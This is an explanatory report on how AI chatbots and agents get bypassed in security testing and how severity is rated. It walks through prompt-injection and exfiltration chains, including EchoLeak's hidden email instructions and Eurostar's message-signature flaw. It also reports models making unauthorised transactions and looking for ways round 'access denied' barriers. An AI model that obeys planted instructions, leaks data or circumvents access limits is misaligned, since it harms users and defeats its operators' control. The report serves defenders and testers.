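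Kroll also assessed a telephone support line on which an AI agent asks callers about their past transactions and then lets them reset their passwords. The agent needs access to the transactions to check the answers, so a successful prompt injection could reveal those answers and let an attacker reset the password and take over the account. Kroll presents this as a possible consequence, not something its testers achieved.

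The client accepted the design because human staff had used the same questions for years. The comparison is reasonable, since callers can deceive people too. But an automated line can take many calls at once, so an attacker who found a working method could use it on far more accounts.

### Three modest faults and an administrator's account

The security firm Quarkslab has published the most detailed account of how a small weakness in a chatbot can become a serious one. While testing a client's live product, its testers began with an ordinary user's account and gained control of an administrator's. To protect the client, Quarkslab demonstrated the attack in 2026 on a replica, a fictional medical assistant. The original model was no longer available, so the demonstration shows how the faults combined but not how often the client's model would have complied.

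The product did not limit how many messages a user could send, so the testers ran a prepared set of attacks with spikee and looked through the replies for odd behaviour. Cobalt found a more direct harm from a missing limit in a fraud detection service, where many demanding queries slowed it or made it unavailable to legitimate users.

Quarkslab's testers noticed that the chatbot would include an image in its reply if a user told it to, and that the web page would display the image. A browser has to contact another computer to load an image, and the request can carry information. An attacker could use this to collect a patient's medical data, but would first have to trick the patient into sending a message the attacker wrote.

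The testers then found that the page also ran code in the chatbot's reply. This is insecure output handling, and the resulting web vulnerability is called cross-site scripting. So far the code ran only in the testers' own browser, so it could not harm anyone else.

The next weakness involved the session cookie, a small piece of data that a browser sends to prove its user has logged in. Someone who copies the cookie can use the account without the password. Websites can stop code on a page from reading the cookie, but this product did not, so the testers could now copy a session cookie, but only their own.

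The last fault let the testers reach other people. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting a conversation owned it. The testers could therefore put the code in one of their own conversations and send its address to an administrator. If the administrator opened it, the code would run in the administrator's browser and send the cookie to the testers, who could then act as the administrator.

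| Weakness | Effect by itself | Specific to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| The page ran code from the chatbot's replies | Code ran in the attacker's own browser | Partly |
| The site did not restrict which code a page could run | None without a way to insert code | No |
| Code could read the session cookie | None without code on the page | No |
| The server did not check who owned a conversation | Users could read one another's conversations | No |

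Even the first weakness was only partly new. The model repeated text that a user had supplied, and the page treated that text as code. The same happens on a shop's website if a customer types code into a product review and the site displays it without checking. Web developers have long known not to trust text from users, but this product's developers trusted the model's text, which a user could control.

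Quarkslab's main recommendation was therefore to treat every reply as untrusted and make it safe before displaying it. It also recommended strict limits on what code a page can run and a proper check on who may open a conversation. Training the model to refuse more requests would have been a poor substitute, because including an image or a piece of code in an answer isn't obviously harmful.

Each of the other repairs would have left some risk on its own. Protecting the cookie would stop the code from stealing it, but the code could still act as the administrator while the page was open. An ownership check would stop ordinary users from opening the conversation, but administrators may have a legitimate reason to review it.

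Quarkslab describes the faults as modest individually. This understates the missing ownership check, which in a medical product would expose patients' conversations even if the chatbot were flawless. But Quarkslab is right that the faults are more serious in combination. A tester who rated each one separately could have given the client a list of minor problems, and the client might have postponed fixing all of them. Kroll similarly warns that chaining can turn a prompt injection from a low risk into a serious one.

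Other testers have found comparable combinations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes a chain that the vendor Rein Security reported in a major retailer's assistant. Eurostar's chatbot was vulnerable to prompt injection and did not verify conversation identifiers, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

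An attacker may be able to compromise an AI product without attacking its model. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes how the researchers compromised a large organisation's AI assistant through ordinary web faults. The public server displayed detailed error pages intended for developers, and one contained an administrator's password. The administrator's account gave the researchers access to every conversation and uploaded file, and let them change how the assistant behaved.

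The break-in also exposed login tokens for the organisation's identity system, which held profiles of millions of current and former staff. The researchers confirmed that one token worked, and the organisation has since fixed the faults. No one had bypassed the model's guardrails, but the assistant's ability to act in other systems still made the break-in worse, because the product stored credentials for those systems.

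Their employer, SRLabs, reports that ordinary faults were the easiest way into the AI products it has tested, and it checks configuration and identity before the model. SRLabs sells this kind of test, but the Quarkslab chain also supports checking in that order. A competent test of any website would have found two of the chain's three main links.

### Faults that researchers found in live products

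Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, had a weakness very similar to the first link in Quarkslab's chain. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that one message of about 400 characters could make Lena produce code that a browser would run (Security Boulevard, *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In*, 2025). The researchers obtained human support agents' session cookies (TechRadar, *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker*).

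Those cookies could have let an attacker log in as support staff. The researchers also warned that an attacker could install hidden access or move further into Lenovo's network, but they demonstrated neither. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lenovo confirmed the fault, said it had taken corrective action and thanked the researchers for letting it do so without putting customers at risk. According to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot*, it is unclear whether criminals had found the fault first.

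EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a clearer example of a guardrail bypass because the attack had to get past several working defences. Copilot, an AI assistant, can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the employee one email (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's prompt injection filter would miss them. The instructions had no effect until Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question from the employee. Copilot then followed them and put confidential information into a web address in its reply. Microsoft had a second filter to remove outside links, but it missed this link because of its form.

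The address belonged to an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without the employee having to click on anything. A third guardrail should have stopped the browser from contacting an unknown website. The researchers got around it by sending the request through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, but the browser gave it a way to send data to an outsider. A list of Copilot's tools would not have shown this route, so testers who assess a model's agency also need to include what other software does automatically with the model's replies.

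According to SRLabs, a prompt injection can do damage only if the model can access private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information to an outsider. EchoLeak met all three conditions. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft, even if the model still followed the hidden instructions.

Aim Security reported the fault in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Reddy and Gujral call the repairs "emergency patches", although they took about four months. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the fault against its customers. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in that the researchers attacked a real product.

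Ratings of EchoLeak's severity differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high) on the same scale.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar fault in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search the web and read a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research collect private information and send it to an attacker's website. The information was sent from the research service instead of the user's computer, so an employer that monitored its staff's computers might have had no record of the theft. The researchers reported the fault in June 2025, and it was gone by early August. There is no public evidence of victims.

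Researchers have continued to find faults of this kind. In August 2026, SC Media reported an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems, but specially prepared content could still send a user's chats to an attacker (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). The security company Check Point found this fault in how ChatGPT's desktop app previewed web content. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September (Capstone Technologies Group, *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

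### Harm done by criminals

Public records sometimes count a researcher's demonstration as harm done by criminals. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news about AI harms. Its entry for the Lenovo fault, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks*, lists 11 articles. The monitor classed ten as reports of an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, and one as a "hazard", meaning that it could occur. One explanation cites the fact that attackers "could steal data" as evidence that harm had already occurred. Counting such entries would overstate how often criminals have succeeded.

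The strongest documented case of criminal harm in 2026 involved Instagram. Its owner, Meta, had introduced an AI support tool to help people recover their accounts. Attackers asked the tool to send a password reset link for someone else's account to an email address they controlled, and it did. Meta explained in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system had failed to check whether the address belonged to the account's owner.

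The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The total is probably an upper limit, because Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state could include owners who had legitimately recovered their own accounts. The attackers could have read private messages and personal details, but Meta did not know what, if anything, they had accessed.

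Attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

The attack probably did not bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, although The Decoder reports that it did. Meta wrote that attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and the hackers who published the method also said it failed against accounts that had it turned on.

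News reports described the attackers as tricking the chatbot, but Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a fault in separate code. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but its explanation fits the published method, in which the attackers made a plain request. The incident was a guardrail bypass under the broad definition, because a security limit failed, but it was not a jailbreak. A tester who asked for a reset on someone else's account would have found the fault at once, but might have missed it by only trying to manipulate the model.

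Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool. Some hijackings reportedly continued for a day after Meta said it had solved the problem, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

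The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was far larger, but it is weaker evidence about guardrails. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the thieves used fake job interviews and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Someone who hijacks an internal tool can use its access even if the model never breaks a rule. Binance responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials linked to the affected engineers, which addresses stolen access rather than a model ignoring its instructions.

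## When does a bypass count as a vulnerability?

Most AI companies treat a bypass as a vulnerability if it exposes another person's data or lets the attacker take an unauthorized action. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes a clear case, in which a malicious link could run code in a signed-in user's ChatGPT session and read private conversations. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, which was rated P1, a label normally used for the most urgent faults.

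People agree much less on whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability when it only makes a chatbot write something it shouldn't. Most of the arguments came up in a dispute over the chatbot of the train company Eurostar.

### Four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot

Ross Donald, a senior tester at the British security firm Pen Test Partners, found the weaknesses in 2025. Eurostar had not hired the firm. Donald reported the weaknesses through Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report faults.

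The most important weakness was in how the server checked conversations. Hackaday (2026) explains that the model kept no memory between messages, so the user's browser sent the whole conversation each time. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that messages that passed the content filter could carry a signature, a code meant to prove they had passed. But the server verified only the latest message's signature. A user could rewrite an earlier message in their browser and then send a harmless one, and the model would receive both.

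Eurostar's filter never checked the altered message, so even a perfect filter would have missed it. Other bypasses rely on disguised text that the filter checks but fails to recognize.

Donald used this gap to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of its model. He also got it to include web page code he chose in its replies, which the chat window displayed without making the code safe. The code ran only in his own browser. Security testers call this self-XSS (cross-site scripting that a person can use only against themselves).

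The last weakness was that the server accepted simple words as conversation and message identifiers, which were supposed to be long random strings. Donald thought an attacker might combine this with the code in replies to plant something in another customer's chat. Donald did not try this, but Quarkslab's testers demonstrated a similar chain against a medical assistant.

Eurostar said the faults had put nobody at risk. Its spokesperson told City AM, in *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data. Pen Test Partners agreed that its prompt injection had not exposed any other user's data.

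That agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hackaday writes that Donald was unable to access other customers' data, but Pen Test Partners told City AM that it had not tried to. So nobody outside Eurostar knows whether the weak identifiers would have let one customer open another's chat. In a commissioned test, the testers could have checked this by using two invented customers.

### Six months from report to publication

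Donald emailed Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no answer. Hackread reports that the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July. He told it to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced the programme and at first could find no record of the report.

During these exchanges, according to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive suggested that continuing to draw attention to the faults could look like blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald's reply that blackmail requires a threat and the firm had made none. Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. It told City AM that it had dealt promptly with issues found in early testing, which is hard to reconcile with a month of silence.

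Accounts of the repairs conflict. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed all four were in place before it published on 22 December. But both Willing and SiliconANGLE quote Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". A hired tester could normally have settled this with a retest.

The firm waited 194 days after its first report before publishing. For comparison, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally gives developers at most 60 days to fix a security vulnerability in a public product.

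### The argument that it was not a vulnerability

A developer who works on the testing tool Promptfoo objected to the word "vulnerability". He wrote that it generally means someone crossed a security boundary and showed that this had an effect. Security boundaries include logins, access rights and the separation between users. The effect might be stolen data, a hijacked account or an action the attacker had no authority to take.

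He then argued that steering a chatbot with no tools or private data does not cross a security boundary. Users can always influence what a language model writes, so getting past Eurostar's filter only changed the text Donald received. The bypass would matter if the filter controlled access to something, but Donald had not shown that it did.

He thought the leaked system prompt didn't change this. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their chat products, so a prompt is not automatically a secret. A company that puts a password in its system prompt has a more serious problem, but there is no report that Eurostar did so.

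He accepted that the code in replies was a real web fault, though a minor one because it affected only the person who caused it. HackerOne's standard list of ineligible findings also includes self-exploitation, unless it affects another account. The conversation identifiers might have been a more serious fault, but the attack on another customer was hypothetical.

He concluded that the report contained expected model behaviour, some sensible improvements and one low-severity bug. He supported the recommended fixes and thought the findings would have been reasonable in an internal review, but he objected to presenting them publicly as AI vulnerabilities.

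Both sides had a commercial interest in how people think about such tests. Pen Test Partners sells penetration tests and gets publicity from its discoveries, while the critic works on a tool that companies can use to test their own products. But Donald had acknowledged that the faults were not very serious, so the two sides disagreed less than the word "vulnerability" suggests.

### Does a weakness need a victim?

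The critic's definition of a vulnerability is stricter than the usual one. NIST's definition covers a weakness in a system or its controls that someone could exploit, even if no one has demonstrated harm. Eurostar built signatures to prove that messages had passed the filter, but failed to check most of them. That failure is a defect in the control, even if the control protected very little.

This is a good reason to record the fault, but it doesn't help much in judging severity. The critic himself called the fault a weakness in how the server trusted the user's browser. A tester can therefore accept most of his argument and still report the fault, with a low rating and an accurate account of what it allowed.

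Careful outsiders also struggle to meet his demand for a demonstrated effect. Someone who reports faults under a public programme usually can't open strangers' conversations to prove it is possible. If a company dismissed every report without such proof, it would reward the researchers who opened them anyway. A company that receives a plausible report can run the missing test itself, with its own accounts.

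Donald was mainly concerned about what would happen once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details. Eurostar could connect it to bookings without anyone rechecking the message filter, and a minor fault would become serious even though the faulty code hadn't changed. But almost any fault would matter more in a more powerful product, so rating the current chatbot as if it already had those abilities would make the rating meaningless. It is more useful to state in the report which new feature should trigger a retest.

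Companies may also misjudge the powers a chatbot already has. A manager might describe a product as only answering questions, but some customer service chatbots can also email customers a transcript of the chat. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes a researcher, Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned more than $50,000 in bounties from customer service chatbots. De Ceukelaire got a chatbot with this feature to send someone else what was in effect a phishing email from the company's own address.

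The critic's argument is weakest when applied to harmful content. If a public model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon, the answer itself is dangerous, even though no customer has lost any data and the model may have no tools. A definition based only on access rights is therefore too narrow to cover every language model product. The critic's objection to the Eurostar report still stands, because Donald's bypass exposed no such content.

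### CERT/CC has issued notes for jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes notes on software vulnerabilities with support from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its notes have covered jailbreaks whose only direct result was harmful text.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that used a false historical setting. It lists the impact as instructions for making weapons or drugs, and possibly the mass production of phishing emails and malware. When CERT/CC repeated the attack, ChatGPT removed the user's message for breaking its policies and then answered it anyway. A guardrail had detected the problem but didn't stop the reply, so this was also a control failure. OpenAI has since addressed the issue.

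Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' models. It lists eight affected services for one and seven for the other. CERT/CC rated the techniques as "low severity on their own", but considered the shared weakness a reason for greater concern.

DeepSeek, one of the companies listed, disagreed with part of this, replying that the model had invented the "system prompt" in the example, so nothing had leaked. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek's service as affected by the first jailbreak in one place and as "not affected" in another. A CERT/CC note is therefore evidence that a respected body considered a jailbreak worth tracking, but not that the vendor agreed or that the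 danger was great.

### How AI companies draw the line

Microsoft argued in 2024 that a jailbreak should not be assigned a severity by itself, because the severity depends on its consequences. A harmful answer that reaches only the person who asked for it is a limited incident. The same technique is more serious if it triggers an automated action or shows content to other people.

Under its current rules, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating normally falls one level, to "important". Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

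Microsoft handles harmful content through a separate process with no severity ratings. It decides only whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the model's answer is and how easily someone could find the information elsewhere. This avoids rating hate speech and stolen email on the same scale, but it leaves developers without a rating to use when they have to choose between two content reports.

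Google excludes content problems from its AI reward programme because it thinks bounties are the wrong format for them. According to SecurityWeek, Google prefers users to report them from within the product, with details of the model and context. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. The rewards apparently depend on how the attack affects the victim rather than on the technique used.

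Another test is whether the bypass gives users something they couldn't easily get without the model. An early 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online. OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

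OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts risks that fall short of a security vulnerability if the harm is plausible and material. Its staff can move reports between this programme and the security one, so a researcher doesn't have to establish whether a problem is a vulnerability before reporting it. However, the rule that an attack on someone's agent must work at least half the time could exclude serious faults. It would rule out an attack that works once in ten tries, even though an attacker may easily be able to send ten emails.

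In a policy dated May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its public bounty programme and asks researchers to email reports of them to a separate address. It also excludes missing cookie protection, one of the faults in Quarkslab's chain, but allows researchers to combine several faults in one report to demonstrate their effect. A report of the whole chain could therefore qualify, even though the cookie fault alone would probably earn nothing.

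Despite these exclusions, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks through their private biology programmes, though conventional security flaws earn larger rewards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserves the $172,000 payout for exceptional critical findings.

Companies have a practical reason to exclude ordinary jailbreaks from public programmes, since a model can fail in countless slightly different ways and paying for each one would be expensive without fixing the underlying weakness. But they also benefit from a narrow definition, because they decide what counts and how much to pay. In AI Frontiers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and a co-author complain that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs.

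Transluce, which has to decide when to warn a developer privately, uses a different definition. It counts a fault as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific repair is feasible. A few severe jailbreaks qualify, including universal ones that someone could use for biological or cyber attacks. Transluce treats most other problems with a model's behaviour as "behavioral flaws" and handles them case by case.

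The condition about repairs makes sense for disclosure, since there is little point in giving a company time to fix something it can't fix, but it would be a poor test of severity. Prompt injection has no complete fix, yet a successful injection attack on a customer's account is as harmful as one that exploits an easily repaired fault.

These differences affect published statistics too. Cobalt's figure for the share of AI findings rated high risk depends on its testers' judgement. A firm that followed Microsoft's rules would leave out some findings that another firm would count.

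### What CVSS leaves out

Penetration testers often rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each fault a score from 0 to 10. Part of the score measures how easy the attack is, based on whether it works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. The rest measures the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means whether the attacker can read data, change it, or stop the system from working.

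In CVSS version 3.1, which is still widely used, the combined loss is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. If all three are zero, the whole score is zero, however easy the attack is.

A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions can score zero under CVSS because it reads no protected data, changes none and interrupts nothing. Version 4.0 lets a rater note a danger to human safety, but the note doesn't alter the base score. CVSS also measures difficulty only coarsely, so an injection that works every time may get the same score as one that works once in 50 tries. Raters can also disagree, as they did over EchoLeak.

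OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is meant to account for agency. Its 2025 draft scores an agent on features such as autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictability, averages the result with the CVSS score, and then adjusts for the threat. This distinguishes a chatbot that only produces text from one that can act. But averaging can make a fault look less serious when the agent's powers are considered. If a fault scores 6.5 under CVSS and the agent scores 4, the average is 5.25. A harmful answer from a model with no tools would still score close to zero.

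AI companies have proposed separate scales for jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft of one, developed with partner organisations, in June 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what the designers of such a scale could learn from CVSS and from newer systems that estimate how likely attackers are to use a fault or how urgently it needs fixing.

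In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own scale for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the criteria are how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria fit a public model much better than CVSS does. They fit a company's own application less well, because they measure what an attacker gains and not how an unsuitable answer affects its reader.

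### The same bypass in three products

Suppose three companies make Eurostar's mistake of having their servers check only the latest message. One company's chatbot answers questions about train times from a public timetable, another's teaches children, and the last can issue refunds to logged-in customers. The table gives the CVSS 3.1 score for an easy attack over the internet that needs no help from a victim.

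| Product | What the attacker gets | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable bot | Off-topic answers and the system prompt | 0, or 5.3 if the rater treats the prompt as confidential |
| Children's tutor | Answers unsuitable for children | 0 |
| Refund assistant | Money, if the model decides who is owed a refund | 4.3 or 6.5, depending on how much the attacker can change |

These scores rank the findings poorly. Leaking the timetable bot's system prompt could score higher than anything the tutor writes to a child, and a direct loss of money is only "medium" on the CVSS scale.

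The Promptfoo developer's argument is convincing for the timetable bot. A user who makes it give a wrong departure time misinforms only himself, and he could get an off-topic poem from any public model. The report should list the fault as a low-severity defect and recommend testing the chatbot again before it is connected to bookings. The rating would be higher if one user's altered conversation could appear on another user's screen.

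The tutor's customer pays partly to keep unsuitable material away from children, so a bypass that produces such material has an effect even if it does nothing else. Microsoft would accept some of this content for investigation but give it no severity rating. The content might also rate low on the Forum's scale, because a description of self-harm gives an attacker no new capability.

The tester should consider who could trigger the fault. A seven-year-old is unlikely to rewrite messages in a browser, but a teenager might, and could show classmates how. It would be worse if an ordinary question produced the same answer, because children could then see it without looking for it.

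The refund assistant's rating depends on whether refunds are checked outside the model. If the refund tool compares every request with the order record and rejects refunds that are not owed, the bypass achieves little more than it did with the timetable bot. If the tool pays every refund the model submits, the customer can take money he is not owed, and the fault deserves a high rating whatever its CVSS score. Microsoft's published scale for prompt injection would not settle the rating, because it covers another user's data and actions on another user's behalf, while here the customer acts on his own behalf and the victim is the shop.

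## What can an organisation do about a bypass?

Suppose the testers report that the shoe shop's chatbot paid a refund after a customer falsely claimed that a manager had approved it. The shop can try to make the model harder to fool, limit what happens when someone fools it, or leave the fault alone.

### Making the model harder to fool

The quickest response is to reword the system prompt, for example by telling the chatbot never to accept a customer's claim that a manager has approved something. This takes minutes, and a written rule can help a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models did office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time. After OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%.

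But 7.4% is far too high for a system that pays out money, and the models in that test faced confusing tasks, not a customer determined to argue. Capitella finds that guardrails written into prompts tend to fail against determined attackers. A stricter prompt may also make the model refuse a refund that a manager really did approve.

The shop could buy a filter that stops messages that look like attacks, or retrain its existing filter on the testers' messages. But an honest customer might also write that the manager had agreed to a refund, and a filter that checks only text cannot verify this. Because attacks are rare, a filter strict enough to block the claim would mostly block honest people. A retrained filter also works best on messages like the ones in the report, and the next attacker may word the claim differently.

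Changing the model can make attacks hidden in web pages and documents much less likely to succeed. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. However, Astra also refused more harmless requests in at least one subject. In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra and its safeguards turned away 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

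Cheaper models may be less resistant to jailbreaks. On a fixed set of jailbreaks designed to get the most dangerous biological help, Astra resisted 98.2% of the time and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, 73.0%. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind. An organisation that switches models also has to repeat its earlier tests, because a system prompt written for one model may work differently on another.

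### Limiting repeated attempts

An attacker with unlimited tries will probably find a bypass. Capitella therefore recommends treating repeated attacks much as websites treat repeated wrong passwords. The product counts each user's suspicious messages and restricts or suspends the account once the count passes a threshold.

This slows down automated search considerably and costs little, but it doesn't stop an attack that works the first time or an attacker who opens many accounts. It can also punish the wrong person, because if a hostile email contains planted instructions, the suspicious activity may appear under the account of the employee who received it.

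Providers run similar schemes. OpenAI may monitor a risky account more closely, have its models refuse more of the account's requests, or ban the account. The company calls this "a coarse tool". All the shop's customers reach OpenAI through the shop's account, so one persistent attacker could lead OpenAI to restrict all of them. OpenAI reduces that risk by letting businesses label each request with an identifier for the customer who sent it, so that it can act against that customer alone.

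These checks also affect legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused task and continue. If the monitor intervenes in a task that runs through the API, the task stops.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

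An organisation can treat the model's output as untrusted and check it before other software uses it, as Quarkslab recommended for the medical assistant. Ordinary code can remove links, images and web page code from every reply, whatever the attacker wrote. The shop would lose clickable links to its boots unless it kept a list of allowed addresses. Such a list can also fail. EchoLeak, for example, sent data out of Microsoft's Copilot through a service that the browser was allowed to contact. Removing links also does not remove false statements from a reply.

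For the refund fault, the relevant output is the model's request to the refund tool. The tool could treat that request as an unproven claim and pay only if the order system contains a manager's approval. The model could then no longer decide who gets money, which reduces its permissions and removes the cause of the finding. But the chatbot would also lose the flexibility to make an exception for a loyal customer whose boots split the day after the deadline.

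Cutting one permission is not enough if the model can reach the same result another way, such as through a tool that issues gift vouchers. The model may look for another route even without an attacker's encouragement. OpenAI tested how its models responded to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these tasks were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other controls that might have stopped the model. The shop should still list every tool that can move money before it declares the fault fixed.

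Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, but reviewing 2,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take about 67 hours of staff time. The shop could send only large refunds to an employee, but an attacker could then make many small claims, so the shop would also need a daily limit.

The employee who gives approval needs to see the order record as well as the model's summary of the case, because whoever fooled the model may also have influenced the summary. If the payment software itself waits for the employee's approval, the model can't skip that step. OpenAI's approval policy was instead an instruction to the model, and even GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time with the policy in place.

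Removing the feature stops the fault but also removes the feature's benefits. It makes sense as a temporary measure when the fault is already causing financial losses and the repair will take weeks. Meta did this with its account recovery tool, but it also had to cancel the password reset links the tool had already sent.

### Accepting the risk

The shop might reasonably accept a fault whose worst result is a poem about a rival's boots. According to Cobalt, many organisations also accept more serious faults, sometimes without consciously deciding to. They put speed first if they don't expect a fault to damage their reputation, cause a major breach or bring a penalty.

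If the shop accepts the risk, it should record who made the decision, what the chatbot could do at the time, and which changes would require a new decision. Without that record, nobody will know to reconsider the risk when the chatbot gains access to payments.

### Why so few serious findings get fixed

Cobalt's clients have fixed only 38% of their high-risk AI findings, partly because they depend on model providers. If the weakness is in the model, a client can report it but can't retrain the model or decide when the provider will. Many companies also lack staff who understand these faults, so they rely on the provider even more. Cobalt reports that the harder repairs involve redesigning the product, coordinating with vendors or retraining models.

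Another reason is that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no exact patch. A developer may only be able to lower the success rate, and then someone has to decide what rate is low enough to close the finding.

This can't be the whole explanation. Prompt injection appears to account for about 40% of Cobalt's high-risk AI findings, judging by how often testers found it and how often they rated it high risk. Even if clients had fixed none of the prompt injection findings, more than a third of the other high-risk AI findings would still be unfixed, compared with 23% for programming interfaces. Companies are therefore also leaving other faults in AI products unfixed, probably including some with well-known fixes.

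Timing helps to explain this. Cobalt describes security teams that join a project late and come under heavy pressure to approve it. Making the refund tool check for a manager's approval might take an afternoon at the design stage, but a week before launch it could mean rewriting the connection to the order system and missing the date.

Senior managers may not realise how many repairs are overdue. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for security repairs of all kinds, but only 15% of the staff who do the repairs agreed. Cobalt, which sells the tests, doesn't publish a count of the reasons why clients left AI findings open, so its explanations are informed opinion.

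### Anthropic's filters have become cheaper and harder to bypass

The best-documented improvement in guardrails is Anthropic's series of Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written description of what the filters should allow and block. Anthropic generates training examples from it, so it can respond to a new threat by changing the description and generating more examples. In the original 2025 paper, one filter checked the user's message and another checked the reply as the model wrote it. The input filter was also meant to block attempts to get around the output filter.

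The 2025 system increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23%. Its first replacement, the filter that reads the whole exchange, was harder to bypass but used 50% more computation. Anthropic then reduced the computation by checking in two stages. A small filter examined all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better filter. The small filter could raise many false alarms because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal.

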